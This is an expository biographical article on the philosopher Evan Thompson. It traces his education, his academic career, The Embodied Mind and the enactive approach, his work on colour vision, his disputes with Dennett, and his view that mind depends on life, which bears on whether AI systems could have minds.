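# Evan Thompson: career, books and the path to writing on AI

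## Education, university posts and honours

Evan Thompson (born 1962) is a philosopher of mind at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He wrote *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with the neuroscientist Francisco Varela and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. The book introduced the enactive approach, which holds that cognition is the activity by which a living body brings forth a world that matters to it. People who debate whether AI systems could have minds cite Thompson for the negative answer that develops from this approach. If having a mind depends on being alive, a system can converse fluently and solve hard problems without having a mind. In the UBC interview *Dr. Evan Thompson on the ideas that shape his research*, he described a book he is starting with the philosopher Alva Noë, *Only Life: AI and the Mismeasure of Mind*. Its thesis is that nothing without life can have a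 mind. He wants to know whether artificial systems can have minds of their own or are extensions of human ones.

Thompson came to that question through cognitive science, phenomenology and Asian philosophy, and he disputes the computational view of mind in much of his work.

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, neuroscience, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. The publisher's description of Thompson's *Colour Vision* (1995) lists much the same disciplines and describes colour research as one of the field's main successes. Colour shows why the disciplines need each other. A neuroscientist can record from cells in the retina, a psychologist can test which shades people tell apart, and a computer scientist can try to write a program that recovers a surface's colour under changing light. Philosophers still ask what sort of thing a colour is, but their answer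 should fit the other disciplines' results.

According to the computational view of mind, thinking is the processing of information by rules or by networks. In the older version, cognitivism, the mind manipulates symbols according to rules, roughly as a conventional computer program does. In connectionism, networks of simple units learn by adjusting the strength of the links between them. Large language models, the AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, are networks of this general kind. The computational view leaves room for machine minds because the processing can happen in any suitable material, including neurons and, in principle, silicon chips.

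Phenomenology is the philosophical tradition, begun by Edmund Husserl, that describes experience as it is lived. It aims to find the structure of an experience rather than its causes in the brain. When someone listens to a melody, for instance, the notes just past still shape how the present note sounds. A description of hearing that left this out would be wrong, whatever the brain was doing.

### Lindisfarne and Amherst

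Thompson was home-schooled in the 1970s at the Lindisfarne Association, an educational and contemplative community founded by his parents, Gail Thompson and the cultural historian William Irwin Thompson, according to his biographical page, *About Evan Thompson*. (Some of his earlier accounts name only his father as founder.) His interest in philosophy began with Asian thought. In a memoir of his education, *Philosophy as a Path* (2012), he recalled watching the television series *Kung Fu* at about the age of 12. His father told him that a line in it came from the *Tao Te Ching*, the founding text of Daoism, and brought him a translation after bedtime. Thompson stayed up late reading it and from then on considered himself a Daoist.

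At Lindisfarne he also saw people from different traditions argue about the mind. At a conference in August 1976, when he was 13, two Tibetan lamas and their translator, the Buddhist scholar Robert Thurman, debated the nature of death with two Zen teachers. The Tibetan side held that a person dies when all heat has left the area of the heart and subtle consciousness has left the body. The Zen teachers defended the modern clinical view that death comes when the brain stops functioning. He met Varela at a Lindisfarne conference in 1977.

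Thurman taught at Amherst College in Massachusetts. When Thompson told him he wanted to study Daoism, Thurman steered him towards Indian and Tibetan Buddhism, predicting that he would find more philosophy there. Amherst put Thompson on its wait list, turned him down, and admitted him the following year. He arrived in September 1979, aged 16, and began studying Chinese. In the spring of 1981, Thurman's three-hour seminar on Indian philosophy captivated him. It set Buddhist thinkers such as Nāgārjuna and Dharmakīrti in conversation with Kant, Hegel, Nietzsche and Wittgenstein. Thompson says he has thought of philosophy this way ever since, and that he includes Indian material in all his philosophy of mind classes.

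Thompson received his A.B. in Asian Studies in 1983 with a thesis on Nishitani Keiji, a twentieth-century Japanese philosopher. Nishitani had studied with Martin Heidegger, a central figure in phenomenology. To answer problems he found in Nietzsche, Sartre and Heidegger, Nishitani drew on Zen and on Madhyamaka, the Buddhist school that denies that anything exists independently of other things. Thompson therefore came to phenomenology partly through Japanese philosophy. He calls the thesis modest and admits that his senior year was more about social life, but he reworked part of the thesis into his first published article, which appeared in *Philosophy East and West* in 1986.

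Thompson later returned to an argument from the 1981 seminar, and his treatment of it is typical of how he combines phenomenology with Buddhist philosophy. Indian and Tibetan Buddhists debated a "memory argument" for the claim that consciousness is reflexive, meaning that every experience includes an awareness of itself. Its premise is that people remember only what they have experienced. A person who remembers yesterday's blue sky can also remember seeing it, so they must have been aware of the seeing as well as the sky at the time. The argument depends on people remembering the seeing itself, and a critic can reply that they remember only the sky and work out afterwards that they must have seen it. Nearly thirty years after the seminar, in an essay for the collection *Self, No Self?*, Thompson used Husserl's phenomenological analyses of memory to defend the Indian philosopher Śāntarakṣita's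 version of the argument against the criticisms of the Tibetan philosopher Tsong Khapa, which the American philosopher Jay Garfield had set out.

### Toronto, Paris and the year with Dennett

After Amherst, Thompson spent six months in Paris, learning French and attending lectures by Jacques Derrida and Jean-François Lyotard, while he applied to graduate schools in philosophy. His father had persuaded him that philosophy was the best academic field for his interests. The University of Toronto's philosophy department had nobody who could judge a thesis on Nishitani, so it asked Richard Hayes, a scholar of Buddhism in other departments, to assess it. Hayes wrote two pages of historical and philosophical criticism and concluded that Thompson had talent.

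At Toronto, Thompson chose to concentrate on philosophy of mind, cognitive science and phenomenology. He wrote his dissertation, *Colour Vision and the Comparative Argument* (1990), between 1986 and 1989, and in the same years studied with Varela at the École Polytechnique in Paris. He received his Ph.D. in 1990. By then he held a two-year postdoctoral fellowship from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, which he took first to the University of California, Berkeley, and then, for 1990–91, to Tufts University near Boston. At Tufts he worked at the Center for Cognitive Studies under Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known defenders of the idea that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of.

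Dennett was teaching a seminar from the manuscript of *Consciousness Explained* while Thompson was finishing *The Embodied Mind*. The two books shared many topics, including the self, colour, evolution and the experience of time, but they were published too close together for either man to respond to the other's. Twenty years later, in *Reply to Commentaries*, Thompson (2011) praised Dennett's generosity as a mentor and named three points on which they differed.

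Thompson and his co-authors disagreed with Dennett about evidence, evolution and functionalism. Dennett's method, heterophenomenology, treats people's reports of their experience as data on how things seem to them, while the scientist stays neutral on whether the reports are true. Thompson and his co-authors thought careful first-person examination of experience had to be part of cognitive science's inquiry, as well as something for it to explain. Dennett also defended adaptationism, which explains the traits of organisms chiefly as good designs that natural selection has favoured, and *The Embodied Mind* criticized it. As a functionalist, Dennett held that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role in the system, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and that anything that fills the role will do, whether it is a brain cell or a circuit. Thompson's side held that an account of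 the mind could not leave out the body so easily. This last dispute bears most directly on AI, because without functionalism, or something close to it, it takes a further argument to conclude that a machine that does what a mind does has a mind.

Dennett reviewed *The Embodied Mind* twice, in 1992 and 1993, and cast himself as a reformer and Thompson, his former fellow, as a revolutionary. In 2011 Thompson allowed that "revolutionary" might have made some sense in the early 1990s and that it suited Varela's picture of himself, but he rejected the label for his own later work. In his view, cognitive science no longer has a single orthodoxy to overthrow. Researchers now use, and often combine, cognitivism, connectionism and what he calls embodied dynamicism, which treats cognition as unfolding over time between brain, body and surroundings. He also acknowledged that grief over Varela's death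 in 2001 had sharpened his tone towards Dennett, and said he would now write with more balance. He describes both men as his mentors.

### University posts from 1989

Thompson's current biography lists no post before 2002. The page *Evan Thompson* on the website Stillness Speaks reposts an older note, in his own words, that covers the earlier years.

| Years | University | Position |
|---|---|---|
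| 1989–91 | Berkeley, then Tufts | Postdoctoral fellow |
| 1991–92 | Toronto | Assistant professor, outside the tenure stream |
| 1992–94 | Concordia (Montreal) | Tenure-stream appointment |
| 1994–96 | Boston University | Tenure-stream appointment |
| 1996–2005 | York (Toronto) | Tenure and associate professorship from 1998; Canada Research Chair from 2002 |
| 2005–13 | Toronto | Full professor |
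| 2013– | UBC | Full professor |

Thompson made his early moves between universities during his research on colour. He worked on *Colour Vision* at Tufts and published it in 1995, while he was in Boston. At York he joined the Centre for Vision Research, where he continued to work closely with experimental scientists. Phenomenology then became part of his job. He held a Canada Research Chair in "Cognitive Science and the Embodied Mind", a federally funded post in the tier for younger scholars. *Consciousness-raising*, a York University notice from the time, places his research across cognitive science, analytic philosophy of mind and phenomenology. He was then also the North American director of the Association for Phenomenology and Cognitive Sciences.

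Leiter Reports' *Philosopher of Mind Thompson from York to Toronto* (2005), a notice on a philosophy blog, dates the start of Thompson's Toronto professorship to 1 July 2005. He taught in the undergraduate cognitive science programme there. His colleagues in the philosophy of biology included Mohan Matthen, whom Toronto hired in the same year, and Dennis Walsh. They argued that natural selection is a statistical summary of births, deaths and matings, not a force that acts on organisms. In 2011 Thompson wrote that this view fits well with the enactive account of evolution.

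He moved to UBC in July 2013. His UBC faculty page, *Evan Thompson*, lists a professorship in philosophy, which he studied in graduate school, and associate memberships in the departments of Psychology and Asian Studies, the latter his subject at Amherst.

### Honours, institutes and Mind and Life

UBC (2013) announced in September that the Royal Society of Canada, the country's senior academy, would induct Thompson as a Fellow on 16 November. He was one of 84 Canadians in that year's group.

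In 2014 Thompson was Numata Visiting Professor at Berkeley's Center for Buddhist Studies, where he planned a seminar that challenged his own combination of interests. In *Buddhism, Phenomenology, and Cognitive Science*, Thompson (2013) described its guiding question as whether Buddhist accounts of the mind are a kind of phenomenology. People who want neuroscientists to take Buddhist philosophy and meditation seriously often assume that they are. If Buddhist texts describe experience, a scientist can use the descriptions without adopting the religion. Some scholars of Buddhism instead read the texts as theories, tied to a metaphysics that does not fit the view that consciousness is a state of the brain. Some philosophers and scientists also doubt that phenomenology is a sound guide to consciousness. The first objection is more awkward for a project like Thompson's, because meditators trained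 in Buddhist categories may find in experience what the doctrine led them to expect.

Thompson was President of the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association in 2021. In his presidential address, he returned to Buddhist philosophy and cognitive science and discussed how each conceptualizes cognition. The association's blog posted a recording, *2021 Pacific Division Presidential Address* (Thompson, 2025).

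Thompson's later honours came close together. He was named a Distinguished University Scholar, a rank that UBC's president confers for research and teaching, according to the university's *Arts faculty named 2025 Distinguished University Scholars*. The Society for Mind–Matter Research chose him for his work connecting cognitive science and philosophy of mind with ways of thinking that start from experience, including Eastern ones, according to UBC's *Professor Evan Thompson awarded the 2026 Mind–Matter Prize*. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters has also made him a corresponding member. UBC's *Evan Thompson joins the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters* is undated but mentions the 2025 distinction.

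Thompson has done much of his work for other scholars through the Mind and Life Institute, which Varela helped to found and which brings scientists together with Buddhist contemplatives, including the Dalai Lama. He served on its planning committees for many years. His profile there lists dialogues in 2003 and 2007, a closing keynote in 2016 and a session on the enactive approach at the 2017 summer school. *Dreamless Sleep and Consciousness* (Thompson, 2014) was one of the master lectures at the institute's 2014 symposium.

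He also directed two summer institutes for university teachers with Garfield and the philosopher Christian Coseru. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a United States federal agency, funded both. The first met at the College of Charleston in South Carolina and dealt with Buddhist and Western philosophy of mind, according to the NEH's *Investigating Consciousness* (2012). The second, in 2018, was on self-knowledge. According to the College of Charleston's *CofC Philosophy Professor Awarded NEH Grant* (2017), its $164,585 grant was for two weeks with 14 contributing faculty from five countries.

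A third, *Self-knowledge for Humans and Artificial Systems*, followed at Berkeley from 14 to 26 June 2026, with Noë in Garfield's place. This time the title referred to AI. PhilEvents lists Berkeley's centre for Buddhist studies among the sponsors. The News-Gazette reported that the 19 participants would follow the problem of self-knowledge from classical philosophy and contemplative traditions to "metacognitive" AI, meaning systems that monitor their own processing.

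## The Embodied Mind and the work with Varela and Rosch

Thompson met Francisco Varela in the summer of 1977, when Thompson was not quite 15 and Varela was 30. They met at "Mind in Nature," a conference that Thompson's father and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson ran at Lindisfarne, then in Southampton, New York. Varela, a Chilean biologist, was known among cyberneticians for his work with Humberto Maturana on autopoiesis, the self-production of living systems. In *Life and mind*, Thompson (2004) recalled being mesmerized by Varela's debate with the physicist David Finkelstein about logic and natural systems, though he could not follow it. The next year Varela became scholar in residence at Lindisfarne in Manhattan and lived with the Thompsons. In *The Embodied Mind: An Introduction*, a post for the philosophy site The Brains Blog, Thompson (2017) described him as a combination of uncle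 and older brother.

Varela was already trying to bring cognitive science and Buddhism together. In the late 1970s he taught in a summer science programme at the Naropa Institute in Boulder, Colorado. According to the acknowledgments in *The Embodied Mind* (Varela, Thompson and Rosch, 1991), a 1979 conference on the two subjects went so badly that its main lesson was how not to proceed. In the summer of 1986 Thompson, then a first-year doctoral student, joined Varela in Paris, and they completed a tentative first draft of the book. They presented its ideas at a conference in New York in 1987 and kept writing in Paris until 1989.

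Eleanor Rosch, a professor of psychology at Berkeley, joined them that autumn, when Thompson moved there. She was an old friend of Varela's and well known for experiments showing that people organize a category such as "bird" around its most typical members. She had also spent many years teaching and researching Buddhist psychology, so she had worked in both of the book's fields. The three wrote several more drafts in 1990–91, sometimes together and sometimes at a distance.

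### From representation to enaction

Most cognitive scientists of the time explained perception and thought in terms of representations. *The Enactive Approach* (Thompson 2017) describes a representation, in the book's sense, as a structure inside a cognitive system that gets its meaning by corresponding to something in an independent outside world. David Marr's influential theory of vision is an example. The light that reaches the eye depends on both the surface it comes from and the illumination. Marr treated seeing as "inverse optics", in which the visual system works back from that light to the properties of the objects. On this view, the world comes ready-made, and the system does well when its internal description matches it.

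Varela and colleagues rejected the assumption that the world and the perceiver are each fixed independently of the other. One reason was that brains change themselves. They quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that this is the main thing brains do, and concluded that a list of inputs and outputs is the wrong way to understand such a system. Thompson later gave an example in the comments under his first Brains Blog post. Two stimuli separated by exactly the same interval can seem simultaneous or successive, depending on the rhythms already under way in the brain when they arrive. Another reason was that what an animal senses and how it moves depend on each other, so the animal always helps select its own input.

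Varela, Thompson and Rosch called their alternative "enaction". It combines two claims, quoted in *Review of The embodied mind* (McClelland, 2017). Perception consists in action guided by perception, and cognitive structures emerge from the recurring patterns of sensing and moving that make such action possible. The body matters because an animal's experience depends on its particular sensory and motor capacities, which are part of a wider biological, psychological and cultural setting. In an interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, Thompson compared locating the mind inside the brain to locating flight inside a bird's wings. A bird needs wings to fly, but flying is something the whole bird does in the air.

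The most obscure part of the theory is the claim that a cognitive system "brings forth" a world. *The Embodied Mind* illustrates this with Bittorio, a simulated ring of simple cells. Each cell is either 0 or 1 and updates according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Varela, Thompson and Rosch dropped the ring into a random "soup" of 1s and 0s, which disturb any cell they touch. One version of Bittorio changes its overall pattern after an odd number of disturbances to the same cell and returns to the old pattern after an even number, though nobody programmed it to tell odd from even. The soup contains both kinds of sequence, but only the odd ones belong to Bittorio's "world" because only they leave its pattern changed.

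Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who defends computational explanations of the mind, told Thompson in 2017 that "bringing forth a world" sounded like idealism, or like a confusion of the world with internal representations of it. Thompson denied both and compared the idea to a biological niche. Sucrose has the same chemical structure whatever lives near it, but it attracts bacteria only because of how their metabolism works, and in that sense the bacteria help to make it food. This answers the charge of idealism but makes the theory less novel. McClelland points out that if the claim is only that everything an organism experiences is relative to its kind, many philosophers already say this about some properties, and the enactive approach extends it to more of them. If the claim is that no world exists beyond experience, the book does not justify it, and Bittorio counts against it, since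 the ring needs a soup that already exists.

### Why the authors turned to Buddhism

Varela, Thompson and Rosch brought meditation into *The Embodied Mind* because of a problem about the self, though a theory of perception didn't require it. They held that cognitive science had already undermined the idea of a single, unified self by explaining thought through many processes that are mostly unconscious. A scientist can accept this and still feel like one continuous person who owns those thoughts. Thompson later called this predicament nihilism, meaning that people cannot stop believing in something that is an illusion according to their own theory.

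*The Embodied Mind* proposes a "circulation" between science and experience, in which each corrects the other. It starts from the work of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist, for whom the body is both a physical structure and something a person lives through from the inside. Circulation requires a way of examining experience that is as disciplined as laboratory work, and Thompson, Varela and Rosch thought Western phenomenology had become too theoretical to supply one. They turned to Buddhism, which had trained attention for centuries and in which the absence of a self was a central teaching. The book argues that a meditator who watches closely finds sensations, feelings and habits coming and going, but no self that has them.

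They then applied the same idea to the world. "Groundlessness" is their name for the view that neither the mind nor the world it knows has an ultimate foundation. On this view, cognition rests only on its own history of embodied activity, and cognition and its objects depend on each other. The closest precedent they found was Madhyamaka's denial that anything exists independently. One argument they took from the school's founder, Nāgārjuna, is that a sight cannot exist unseen, so the seer, the seeing and what is seen are inseparable. McClelland dismisses this as weak word-play, and he has a point. Nothing counts as a sight until someone sees it, but a mountain may have existed before anyone saw it.

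Varela, Thompson and Rosch drew on Nishitani Keiji, the subject of Thompson's undergraduate thesis, to explain why the loss of every foundation need not lead to despair. As Walmsley (2017) explains in a review of *The Embodied Mind*, they held that nihilists are still grasping for solid ground, and that when they find none they treat its absence as the ground. In their view, people who gave up the search would lose much of their anxiety about themselves and become more compassionate. The book's cognitive science neither supports nor refutes this ethical hope.

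### Colour as the test case

Colour is one of the book's central examples of enaction, and Thompson knew the science well. Varela, who ran experiments on colour vision in birds, had suggested that Thompson write his dissertation on how colour vision differs between species. Thompson wrote it in Varela's laboratory while the two worked on the book.

The human retina has three types of colour receptor, and a person can match the colour of any light by mixing three suitably chosen lights. Drawing partly on Thompson's work, Allen (2009) reports in *Inter-species variation in colour perception* that cats, squirrels and rabbits need only two, while pigeons, goldfish and ducks need at least four. Bees also need three, but their range extends into the ultraviolet and stops short of the deepest reds.

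An extra type of colour receptor may add new kinds of colour, not just finer shades. Philosophers and vision scientists usually arrange human colours in a space with three dimensions: hue, saturation and lightness. Some hues, such as orange, look like blends of two others, but no hue looks like a blend of three. Pigeons seem to process colour signals through at least four channels, so their colour space may have another dimension and contain three-way blends that no human has seen. This is an inference from physiology and behaviour, since no one can check what a pigeon experiences.

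Thompson used these facts against two familiar views of colour. Objectivists hold that colour is in the object. The version he opposed identifies it with surface reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface sends back at each wavelength. This view is attractive because reflectance stays the same when the light changes, which would explain why a lemon looks yellow both at noon and at dusk. In his dissertation, Thompson (1990) replied that colours as animals experience them have a structure that reflectance lacks. For example, orange looks mixed and red does not, but nothing in the reflectances themselves corresponds to that difference. His "comparative argument" adds evidence from other species. If colour vision existed to detect reflectance, different animals should all do that same job with more or less success. He found no single property of the environment that their visual systems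 all detect.

Subjectivists held that colour is a product of the nervous system. Thompson thought this left out the animal's surroundings. Colour vision evolved together with the colouring of things such as flowers and feathers, and describing neurons alone cannot explain what an animal's colour distinctions are for. He concluded that colour is a property that arises from the interaction between perceiving animals and their environments, a position he named "ecological experientialism". *Ways of coloring* (Thompson, Palacios and Varela, 1992) extended this account to vision in general, which it described as the guidance of activity in an environment that the activity itself largely determines. Thompson developed the account in *Colour Vision* (1995), using the psychologist James Gibson's ecological theory of perception. His paper *Colour vision, evolution, and perceptual content*, published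 the same year, replied to the philosopher David Hilbert, who had defended the reflectance view. Thompson argued that colour vision gives animals stable categories for sorting things and does not serve to measure reflectance.

A colour realist can accept all the biology and still resist the conclusion. Allen notes that variation between species threatens mind-independent colour only if the colours they see exclude one another. A square thing can't also be round, but it can be heavy. Perhaps human colours and pigeon colours are compatible families of properties, like shape and weight, so that a berry has one of each and each species sees its own. A pigeon can fail to see human green without seeing the berry as *not* green. This seems to me the best reply, and it changes what the comparative argument can prove.

 

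The argument still works against the idea that colour vision has the single job of detecting one property in every species. It does not rule out a world with many more colours than any one animal can see. Thompson can reply that only an animal's needs and history explain why such different surfaces belong together as "red". The realist can reply that this explains which colours an animal notices, not which ones exist. Watkins and Shech (2025) defend the realist view that colours are objective in *The Metaphysics of Color*, but call it a minority opinion.

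McClelland raises a different objection, that placing colours neither simply in the object nor simply in the head does not by itself count against representation. John Locke had already taken such a position when he described colours as powers of objects to affect certain observers in certain ways, and a mind could represent those powers.

### Dennett's reviews and the dispute over representation

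Daniel Dennett reviewed *The Embodied Mind* in *New Scientist* (*Review of Varela et al. & Edelman*, 1992). He credited Varela, Thompson and Rosch with a deep understanding of cognitive science and original ways of posing its basic questions. He was "almost entirely unpersuaded" that Buddhism and Merleau-Ponty offered insights unavailable elsewhere, and suspected that the book's good ideas owed less to these sources than the three believed. But he agreed that cognitive science should take account of meditative states.

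Dennett's longer review (1993), in the *American Journal of Psychology*, examines the book more deeply than the other. He conceded that the idea of a ready-made world is an oversimplification, but asked how much that matters to research. He argued that living things helped to make the atmosphere, yet a biologist can usually treat its composition as constant because what organisms do locally barely changes it. Colours likewise evolved together with eyes, but looking at a tomato doesn't change its colour. The book's best example of a different kind of research was the work of Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots that got around without a detailed internal model of the world. Dennett predicted that anyone who tried to go beyond the simplest creatures would end up reintroducing something very like representation.

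Thompson replied in 2011, when Dennett made similar criticisms of a later book. He accused Dennett of the familiar ploy of acknowledging the rival view, claiming to have allowed for it already, and carrying on exactly as before. His more substantial answer was that any system can be studied from outside, as something that turns inputs into outputs. This is often useful, but it can hide patterns that come from the system's internal dynamics, especially the way an organism maintains itself while its materials change.

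Piccinini pressed the point about representation again in 2017, under *The Enactive Approach*. He argued that animals cope so well with their surroundings because their brains build and use internal models, and that the robots that came after Brooks's use the best representations their designers can construct. Thompson accepted that cells in the retina vary reliably with what is in front of the eye. He denied that this amounts to meaning and said that calling it "representation" explains nothing without a theory of how brain activity comes to mean something. Piccinini offered a theory in which a brain state represents a fact if it carries information about that fact and has the function of doing so in order to guide the organism. Thompson replied that such theories assume more definite biological functions than he could accept and a picture of natural selection that he rejected, and that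 a proper answer would need more space. His demand for a theory of meaning is reasonable, but he only sketched a reply to the leading candidate.

### What Thompson took back

MIT Press published the revised edition in paperback in January 2017, although Thompson's website and some library catalogues date it to 2016. The 1991 text is unchanged apart from minor corrections. Thompson and Rosch each added an introduction, and Jon Kabat-Zinn, who created the mindfulness-based stress reduction programme, wrote a foreword.

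Thompson used his introduction and his Brains Blog posts to withdraw much of what the book had said about phenomenology and Buddhism. In *The Embodied Mind in Hindsight* (2017), he wrote that he and his co-authors had been wrong to treat the tradition of Husserl and Merleau-Ponty as a failed project and to present Buddhist philosophy as a product of meditation. Scholastic habits, doctrine and arguments with non-Buddhist rivals all shaped that philosophy, which may sometimes have shaped meditation in turn. Buddhist theorists held that the mind is a series of separate moments, and meditators who had learned this theory may have come to experience their minds that way.

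His remaining retraction affects the book's evidence most. Thompson, Varela and Rosch had argued that mindfulness shows consciousness to be full of gaps, as though observing it did not change it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, objected in his review that the effort of looking inward changes experience, so it cannot show what experience is like the rest of the time. Thompson came to agree. In the comments he added that if meditation were a rigorous method like experiment, it would be hard to explain why Indian traditions interpret its results so differently. He now compares it to dance, a bodily skill whose meaning depends on the tradition of practice. This fits the enactive approach better than inner observation did, but it means that meditators' reports can no longer independently confirm that there is no self. McClelland thinks the retractions should have gone further, because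 cognitive science may give people reason to revise their idea of the self, from a fixed thing to a changing pattern, without denying that selves exist.

Thompson kept the enactive approach but gave it a stricter foundation. With the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, he defined an autonomous system by two conditions. The first, operational closure, means that the processes in a network depend on one another. In a cell, the membrane holds in the chemicals that metabolism needs, and metabolism produces the materials that repair the membrane. Closure alone is too easy to satisfy, and Thompson gives a cellular automaton, the kind of program Bittorio is, as a trivial case. The second condition, precariousness, means that each process would run down and stop without the others. A living cell meets this condition, and has to keep taking in matter and energy to hold off its own decay. Bittorio,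 the 1991 example of how a system could bring forth a world, does not meet it.

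## Life, consciousness and Buddhism: the books from 2007 to the present

Thompson based his next major book, *Mind in Life* (2007), on the difference between a system like Bittorio and a living cell. In it he argued for life–mind continuity, the thesis that life and mind share the same principles of self-organization, and that the principles of mind are an enriched version of those of life.

Thompson was trying to make progress on the explanatory gap between living things and consciousness. Scientists can match experiences with brain activity, but they can't say why that activity should feel like anything. In his 2004 tribute to Varela, he had blamed part of the difficulty on the way philosophers describe it. They define the body as structure and mechanism, define consciousness by properties that no account of structure and mechanism captures, and then ask how one could produce the other.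 He proposed to start from the living body, which a biologist studies from outside and a person also feels from within. The question is then how a living body comes to feel, which he called the "body–body problem". It may be no easier to solve, but both sides of it concern life, so biology can contribute to an answer.

### From self-production to sense-making

Maturana and Varela devised the theory of autopoiesis to define what makes something a living individual. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, follows Di Paolo in calling their two conditions self-production and self-distinction. A living system is a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself and marks itself off from its surroundings as a separate unit. Its materials can change, as they do when a calf grows into a milk cow, as long as it keeps its organization, the relations that make it the kind of system it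 is.

The definition leaves out reproduction because an individual has to exist before it can reproduce. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti included heredity in his rival model of minimal life, the chemoton. He reasoned that only life able to continue across generations could have been the ancestor of life today.

Autonomy, which Thompson and Di Paolo defined by closure and precariousness, is a broader concept than autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is the kind of autonomy in which the processes that depend on one another are chemical reactions. Thompson also counts nervous systems, immune networks and insect colonies as autonomous. They are not autopoietic themselves, but each depends on living cells that are.

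In 2004 Thompson still treated autopoiesis as necessary and sufficient for life. By *Mind in Life* he doubted that it was sufficient, because researchers had found that something much simpler than a cell could meet the definition. A membrane that catalyses its own production can rebuild itself and stay distinct from its surroundings without any metabolism inside it, but it does not respond when those surroundings change. Di Paolo had proposed "adaptivity" as the missing condition. An adaptive system can register whether it is moving towards or away from disintegration and changes its behaviour accordingly. Thompson now defines a living individual as a system that is both autopoietic and adaptive.

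A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets both conditions. Receptors in its membrane detect sugar, and it swims straight by rotating its flagella together like a propeller. It holds its course as long as the concentration keeps rising. If the concentration falls, it tumbles at random until it finds a direction in which the concentration rises again, so its sensing and movement depend on each other.

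A chemist could describe every step of a cell's movement towards sugar without calling the sugar food. Thompson told Piccinini that sugar is food only because of the cell's metabolism. The cell needs sugar to go on existing, so more sugar is good for it and a toxin is bad for it. Thompson, following Varela, calls this activity sense-making. He uses "sense" to mean both significance and direction, since the sugar matters to the cell and the cell heads towards it.

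The sugar also acts on the cell. While writing *The Embodied Mind* with Varela, Thompson worried that Varela's talk of organisms "enacting" their worlds sounded like idealism, so he kept rewriting the sentences to have organism and environment bring the world forth together. In 2011 he agreed with the philosopher Donn Welton that sucrose draws the bacteria up the gradient and so helps make itself an attractant. He still gave the organism a special role because it can adjust its exchanges with the environment to its own ends, as a bird does when it glides on the wind.

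It is less clear that any of this should be called "mind". The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objected that Maturana and Varela's slogan "living is cognition" confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson replied that every organism is adapted as long as it stays alive, and that cognition is the activity by which it stays that way. The philosopher Albert Newen held that activity is not enough, and that a system has only mechanisms, not norms, unless it represents its goals internally. Thompson answered that the norm lies in the relation between the cell and its surroundings, so nothing inside the cell has to represent it.

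Thompson's answer to Newen explains how things can go well or badly for a bacterium, but it doesn't show that the bacterium thinks. In the same 2011 replies, he moved some way towards his critics, saying that he would now describe living as sense-making and cognition as one kind of sense-making. A single cell has no cognition in the phenomenologists' sense, which requires awareness of objects that have hidden sides and a setting. This change makes the continuity thesis more plausible but less startling, since few biologists would deny that bacteria respond to what is good or bad for them.

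In 2011 Thompson was confident that life is sufficient for mind in the broad sense, but not that it is necessary. That depends on whether a system could be autonomous without any autopoietic parts. He found such a system conceivable, but doubted that it could build and regulate its own sensors and limbs without something like a metabolism. "Here I admit to being unsure," he wrote. *Only Life*, the book he is starting with Noë, takes the stronger position that life is necessary for mind.

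### Dennett on autopoiesis and design

Thompson made these replies in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had invited philosophers to comment on *Mind in Life*. Dennett was the most dismissive. By Thompson's account, Dennett thought autopoiesis was virtually the same as Gánti's chemoton, and both were generalized versions of cell theory, the nineteenth-century principle that organisms consist of cells and that cells come from other cells. Dennett said autopoiesis predicted nothing that biologists didn't already understand.

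Thompson conceded the similarity to the chemoton, but he argued that the cell theory takes the cell for granted, without explaining what organization makes a cell an individual or how that organization could assemble itself from simpler chemistry. He pointed to research that the concept had guided, including chemists' work on micelles, tiny clusters of molecules that catalyse their own formation and serve as models of the first cells.

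This shows that autopoiesis raises a distinct question and has been useful to people working on that question. But it doesn't fully meet Dennett's challenge to name a prediction or explanation comparable to those biologists have drawn from the idea of an evolutionary arms race. Thompson replied that "arms race" is only a metaphor, and that the predictions come from mathematical models of coevolving species. A critic can say the same of autopoiesis, since its predictions also come from detailed models. The micelles are also an awkward example, because they helped show that autopoiesis is not enough for life.

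Dennett and Thompson also disagreed about whether organisms are artefacts. Dennett recommended the "design stance", in which a biologist asks what a part is for, as an engineer does when taking apart an unfamiliar machine. He argued that the stance works as well for organisms as for machines, and that natural selection can produce design without a designer. Thompson accepted that the stance is often useful, but he objected to inferring that organisms really are natural artefacts because biologists can treat them as designed. He thought this confused a way of studying organisms with what organisms are.

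Thompson is right that the step needs a further argument. But he had written in *Mind in Life* that whether a system counts as autonomous depends on context and on the observer's interests, so Dennett could reply that autonomy is a stance too. Thompson makes a better argument by comparing cells with computers. DNA and the rest of the cell produce and depend on each other, whereas hardware and software are independent. That difference is in the systems themselves, and it gives a reason to think that a description in terms of design leaves something out.

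Dennett also regards large molecules as simple agents, and gave the example of motor proteins, which carry cargo along fibres inside the cell. Thompson set three conditions for agency, drawn from work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must maintain its own organization, adjust its own interactions with its surroundings, and generate the norms by which those interactions go well or badly. A bacterium looking for sugar meets all three, but a motor protein does not. Thompson said that without such conditions the planets would be agents. The conditions are clear, but the planets are a poor comparison because a motor protein, unlike a planet, has a function. Dennett could still use "agent" in a weaker sense for things with functions.

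### Whether all life is sentient

A bacterium that makes sense of its world might also feel something. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson examines biopsychism, the view that every organism is sentient. He defines sentience as the capacity to feel, which includes feeling things as pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. He does not address artificial sentience.

Biopsychism has a simple argument in its favour. Every living thing is an adaptive, autonomous system, and every such system makes sense of its surroundings. Sense-making involves attraction and repulsion, which are feelings, so every living thing feels. Thompson thinks the argument goes wrong in treating attraction and repulsion as feelings. A bacterium moves towards sugar and away from toxins, but "attraction" can describe that movement without implying that sugar is pleasant to the cell.

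The argument may also apply too widely. Sense-making comes from autonomy in general, and immune systems and insect colonies may also be autonomous. Hardly anyone thinks that an immune system is a sentient individual. A defender of biopsychism therefore needs to explain why organisms in particular have feelings, and Thompson finds no explanation in the enactive theory itself.

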